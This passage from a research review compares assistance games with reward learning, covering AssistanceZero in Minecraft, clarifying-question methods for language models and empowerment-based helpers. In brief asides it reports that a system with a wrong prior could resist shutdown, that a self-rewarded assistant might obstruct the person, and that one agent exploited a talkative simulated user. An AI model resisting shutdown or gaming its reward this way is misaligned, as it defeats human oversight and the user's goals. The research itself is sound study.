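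That reply works only if the assistant knows what it doesn't know, and the robot with odds of 18,000 to 1 shows how it might not. Russell concedes in his report that a system with a wrong prior can come to believe, falsely, that it knows people's preferences perfectly, and can then resist shutdown. Shah also grants that the safety margin may be narrow, since a slightly wrong model of humans could produce a slightly wrong reward function with terrible results. He isn't sure that it would, because people give so much evidence that they don't want to be murdered. When another participant doubted that anyone could infer humanity's deeper wishes from everyday actions, Shah answered that a realistic assistant would also use what people say.

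In the 2020 paper's comparison, though, the deference objection favors assistance over reward learning. A two-phase reward learner stops consulting Alice when its learning phase ends, however unsure it still is, while an assistant continues until it is confident enough.

A post on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, called Russell's assistance-game agenda "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", and linked to Shah and another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, as support. A commenter objected that neither link supported the claim. Shah agreed that the post misdescribed his view, and pointed out that he and colleagues had used deep reinforcement learning to solve assistance games. He added that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have turned out "very assistance-flavored", though he doubted that research on assistance games had much to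 do with it. He said that people could count him as mildly against further work in the area. Turner told the commenter that he was moderately confident the agenda was mostly irrelevant.

Chan's view is closer to Turner's. He says assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022 the standard method was RLHF, which has no person acting alongside the AI and does not explicitly account for people being unsure of what they want.

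## Have the same behaviours appeared in larger systems?

Two of the three kitchen behaviours have appeared in larger systems. Some assistants now infer what a person wants from that person's actions while helping, and others choose questions by how much the answers would improve the result. There is less evidence of assistants that plan their work around an answer they will get later. None of the later studies described here reruns the kitchen examples or compares an assistant with a reward learner in the same environment with the same human model.

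### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment is the most ambitious test so far. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant helps build it on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The researchers estimate that there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. The houses come from a public collection, and the test houses did not appear in training.

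The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It can't ask questions, so the experiment mainly tests the third kitchen behaviour, learning from what someone does while helping them. The experiment is also slightly relevant to the pie crust example, because a good assistant can start by digging the foundation, which requires very little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

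The team first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy directly from rewards. PPO easily learned to build a house when it had the plan, but learned to do almost nothing without it. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and the shared reward also varied with the person's actions, so the clearest signal was to leave blocks alone. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing correct blocks. With both changes, it built 7% of the house. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded this way may have a reason to stop the person from building.

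AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a system that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with search. AlphaZero's network rates the possible moves and estimates how well the game will go. This is enough in chess, because the rules determine what each move does and who has won. An assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which blocks will earn points, so AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's next action and the kind of block that belongs at each position.

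Before acting, the assistant runs many simulations of the future:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new state and adds both actions to the imagined history, h′.
4. It scores the step by its average reward, Σ p(θ | h′) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where p(θ | h′) is the network's prediction of the plan after that history.
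5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't tried, estimates the reward still to come, and uses the total to update its ratings of the earlier actions.

The reward adds up position by position, so the sum in step 4 can be computed from ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in all, instead of going through 10⁴⁰⁰ plans one at a time. If stone belongs at some position with probability p, placing it there has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. If the person's next few actions are likely to show whether stone belongs there, the search can favour doing something else first. A reward learner's acting module doesn't use the updated belief in this way.

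The researchers first tested the assistant with a simulated person, a network trained to imitate human builders. Alone, the simulated person completed 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80%. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person placed or broke only 158 blocks. In a separate test, the researchers removed the assistant network's memory of earlier steps, and its contribution fell from 25% to about zero, so the assistant evidently depends on what it has seen during the episode.

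Removing the search after training, however, made no difference to how much the network helped. Training had produced a network that acts like an assistant without explicit planning, which bears on Shah's doubt about whether deep learning would find programs that reason like assistants. But the network learned by copying the results of a search and practising with a simulated person.

### Which simulated person to train with

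To build their human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people. They compared eight models, including some that pursue reward and some that imitate the recordings. After five minutes, people had built 42% of a house on average. A reward-seeking model based on AlphaZero had built 97%, and the imitation model that best predicted people's actions had built 17%. A model that combined imitation with search had built 44%, and the team used it for the remaining experiments.

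The assistants trained with the reward-seeking models did worst when the researchers paired them with other simulated people. Those models reflect an assumption common in textbook examples, that people are nearly optimal.

### Comparison with other assistants

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learn by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, and acts when it is confident, much like a tool that autocompletes code. The other started from that model and received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the usual RLHF process. The results with the new simulated person were:

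| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This is a large difference, but neither of the other methods estimates a reward function and then plans with it, so the table doesn't compare assistance with reward learning. Laidlaw and colleagues left out full RLHF because people would have to judge single actions, such as whether moving left is better than moving up, which is hard. They also don't report a more direct test, which would keep AssistanceZero's network and search but hold its prediction of the plan fixed during each search. The planner would then treat its current belief as final, as a reward learner does.

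The researchers tested the assistant with 16 real people, who each built the same house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant they had. On average, the participants rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

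Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. A robot that had to watch someone build a complete house before helping with the next one couldn't do this. But every participant was copying a house that the game displayed, so nobody had to work out what they liked or had a reason to change their mind. The study therefore doesn't cover the problem Chan studied, in which people are still learning their own preferences.

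Lazarski and Fernández Fisac come somewhat closer to a direct comparison, though only in their two-shape block task and without human participants. Their first robot interprets each move as if an expert working alone had made it, as standard inverse reinforcement learning does. If the robot initially gives shape A a probability below 1/3, a person who wants A can't get it. Whether she puts her block beside the others or on top of them, the robot puts the last block in the other position and completes B.

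The second robot expects her to choose moves that inform it. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, since that move fits only B. The robot therefore takes "beside" to mean A and completes A whatever its prior was. However, both robots combine learning and acting, since each watches a move and then responds within the same task. They differ in their model of the human. The second robot will also build A by mistake if a person who wants B chooses "beside" without thinking about what the move signals.

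### Language models that ask

Language models can ask questions, so researchers can use them to test the behaviour that the Minecraft assistant couldn't show. In *Assistance with large language models* (2022), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger trained GPT-3 to ask for clarification before answering a vague question. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov also co-authored the kitchen paper. The training data included 1,771 short dialogues in which a person asked a vague question and an assistant asked what they meant before answering.

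The model that could ask questions gave exactly correct answers to 16.1% of vague questions, compared with 14.0% for a model that always answered directly. A second copy of GPT-3 played the user. On clear questions, the share of exactly correct answers barely changed. The model often failed to ask when it should have, with an error rate of 44.6%. When the researchers balanced the training data between clear and vague questions, this rate fell to 7.1%, but the answers got worse, probably because there was much less data.

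These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but how the model learned still matters. It learned by imitating people who ask questions. It had no reward function to maximise and did no planning, so it could acquire a habit of asking without calculating what an answer was worth.

Later methods choose questions more deliberately. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), a model writes several possible solutions to an ambiguous task and picks the question that would divide them most evenly. With eight equally likely solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four removes one bit of uncertainty, while one that separates a single solution from the other seven removes about 0.54 bits on average. But if that single solution would be disastrous for the user, the second question may be better.

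Rewarding a model for gaining information can also produce bad questions. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed another detail each time. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. An assistance game removes part of this incentive because it gives no bonus for learning, but an assistant would still exploit an unrealistically talkative user if there were no penalty for asking questions.

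*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of the argument about Martians. Its language model assistant, REVOIR, is based on the theory of assistance games. REVOIR keeps a small set of weighted guesses about what the user means, drafts some questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how good its response would be after each answer. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user of reading and answering it.

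On a set of ambiguous queries, the team compared REVOIR with a version that chose the most informative question instead, and with a system that kept asking until it was certain enough. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, all three gave answers of similar quality, with the first alternative slightly ahead. But both alternatives asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. The first comparison is especially useful because the two systems differ mainly in how they value a question. It suggests that an assistant that asks only what matters for its plans can skip many questions with little loss in answer quality.

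### Acting first and accepting corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. In a test with a smaller model, REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections combined than when its first answer was final, while all the other methods needed more. REVOIR takes into account that acting may prompt a useful correction, so it doesn't always have to ask first. Of these language models, this one comes closest to the first kitchen behaviour, because the assistant chooses what to do now in light of what the person will tell it later.

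People seem to do something similar. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined about 100 dialogues in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. When a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to two things, the builders almost never asked which. They acted on a guess and often checked afterwards with a question such as "like that?". They did ask beforehand about missing details of the task, such as a colour or a direction.

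Language models in the builder's position were more likely than human builders to ask about ambiguous phrases. Of 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the scene, the best model asked a relevant question about five, and the human builders about none. The models were instructed to include a question if anything was unclear, but the human builders were not, so the counts aren't a fair comparison of their natural habits. Madge and colleagues also didn't measure whether the questions helped. In one dialogue, a question from the model might have prevented a mistake by the builder, but guessing can be better than asking when a wrong block takes a second to remove.

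An assistant can also answer several interpretations of a request at once. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant to choose between asking a question and giving this kind of answer, depending on which earns more reward. Like the crust, such an answer is useful for several things the person might want, though it takes longer to read.

### Do good questions require assistance?

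REVOIR's other test used cooking tasks in a simulated household with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even a system that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

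In this test, though, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it settled on a plan, while the methods it was compared with could ask as they went along. By the definitions in the 2020 paper, that makes it closer to a two-phase reward learner that can predict well how it will use the answers. The result is good evidence for asking relevant questions, but not for asking them partway through the task. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so unlike the ideal assistant in the Martian example, it can't weigh asking now against asking later.

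I therefore think most of the language model results support asking well-chosen questions more than they support assistance as a design. The test with corrections is stronger evidence for assistance, because REVOIR did better by anticipating information that would arrive after it acted. But its users were simulated too. In 72 of 89 cases, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer, which is encouraging but doesn't show how real people would react to the questions.

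Capable models do not necessarily work out for themselves that they should ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whatever they had assumed the user meant.

### Helping without working out the goal

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) offers an alternative to both designs. Its assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment, meaning their influence over what happens next. Empowerment is measured as the mutual information between the person's current action and the future state, or how much knowing the action helps to predict that state. It is zero if every action leads to the same place, and one bit if the person chooses evenly between two actions that lead to entirely different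 places. An assistant can raise it by moving an obstacle out of the way, without knowing where the person wants to go.

The researchers tested this in a grid with movable obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with simulated people in both. In one cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91 on average, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards and 69 for one that acted at random. In the other two kitchens, the reward-inferring assistant roughly matched the random one. It is therefore a weak baseline, and these results don't show that the researchers' assistant would beat a good assistance-game solver.

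Empowerment is relevant to the first kitchen behaviour, because making the crust keeps all three pies possible. An assistant in the kitchen example keeps the fillings open because Alice will answer, and once she has, it has no reason to protect the other two. An empowering assistant, by contrast, values her influence for its own sake. The researchers prove that empowerment gives a lower limit on people's average reward, but only under strong assumptions, including that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. They also point out that a family who decide to have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, and that an assistant should not get in their way.

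### When people ignore good advice

An assistant that knows the goal can still do harm if it misjudges the person. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies assistants that can only make suggestions. In its example, going left at the start earns 0.5, while going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without help, inexperienced users go left at the start, and if they reach the second choice they pick at random.

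The best plan is to go right twice, so suppose the assistant suggests that, and the user follows each suggestion with probability α. The expected result is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

The first term covers users who ignore the first suggestion and receive 0.5. The second covers those who follow it, whose second choice is then worth α on average. At α = 0.25 the total is about 0.44, which is worse than no help. The advice helps only if users follow it more than half the time. For less obedient users, the assistant should suggest going left.

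In a navigation task with simulated users, Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimated how users behave and how often they accept advice, and planned around both. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did significantly better than an assistant that always suggested the ideal move. Performance suffered most when an assistant greatly overestimated how often users would accept advice. The study doesn't test any of the three kitchen behaviours directly, but it supports the idea behind all of them, that an assistant should plan around the person's likely reactions.

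### What the guarantees cover

For repeated assistance games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee about 63% of the best fixed strategy's reward, minus a shortfall. This guarantee also depends on the person's behaviour. Over T rounds, their upper limit on the shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code that links her actions to its strategies, the limit shrinks roughly as T^(−1/2), and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

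These guarantees hold only if the person also follows a learning algorithm and the assistant finds out the reward after every round. A household robot can't count on either. The running time also grows polynomially with the number of possible preferences, which is manageable for a thousand preferences but not for 10⁴⁰⁰. AssistanceZero can handle that many because houses have regularities that a network can learn, but it has no guarantee. The matching hardness result limits what an efficient algorithm can guarantee across all repeated games, but an assistant could still do much better in a particular one.
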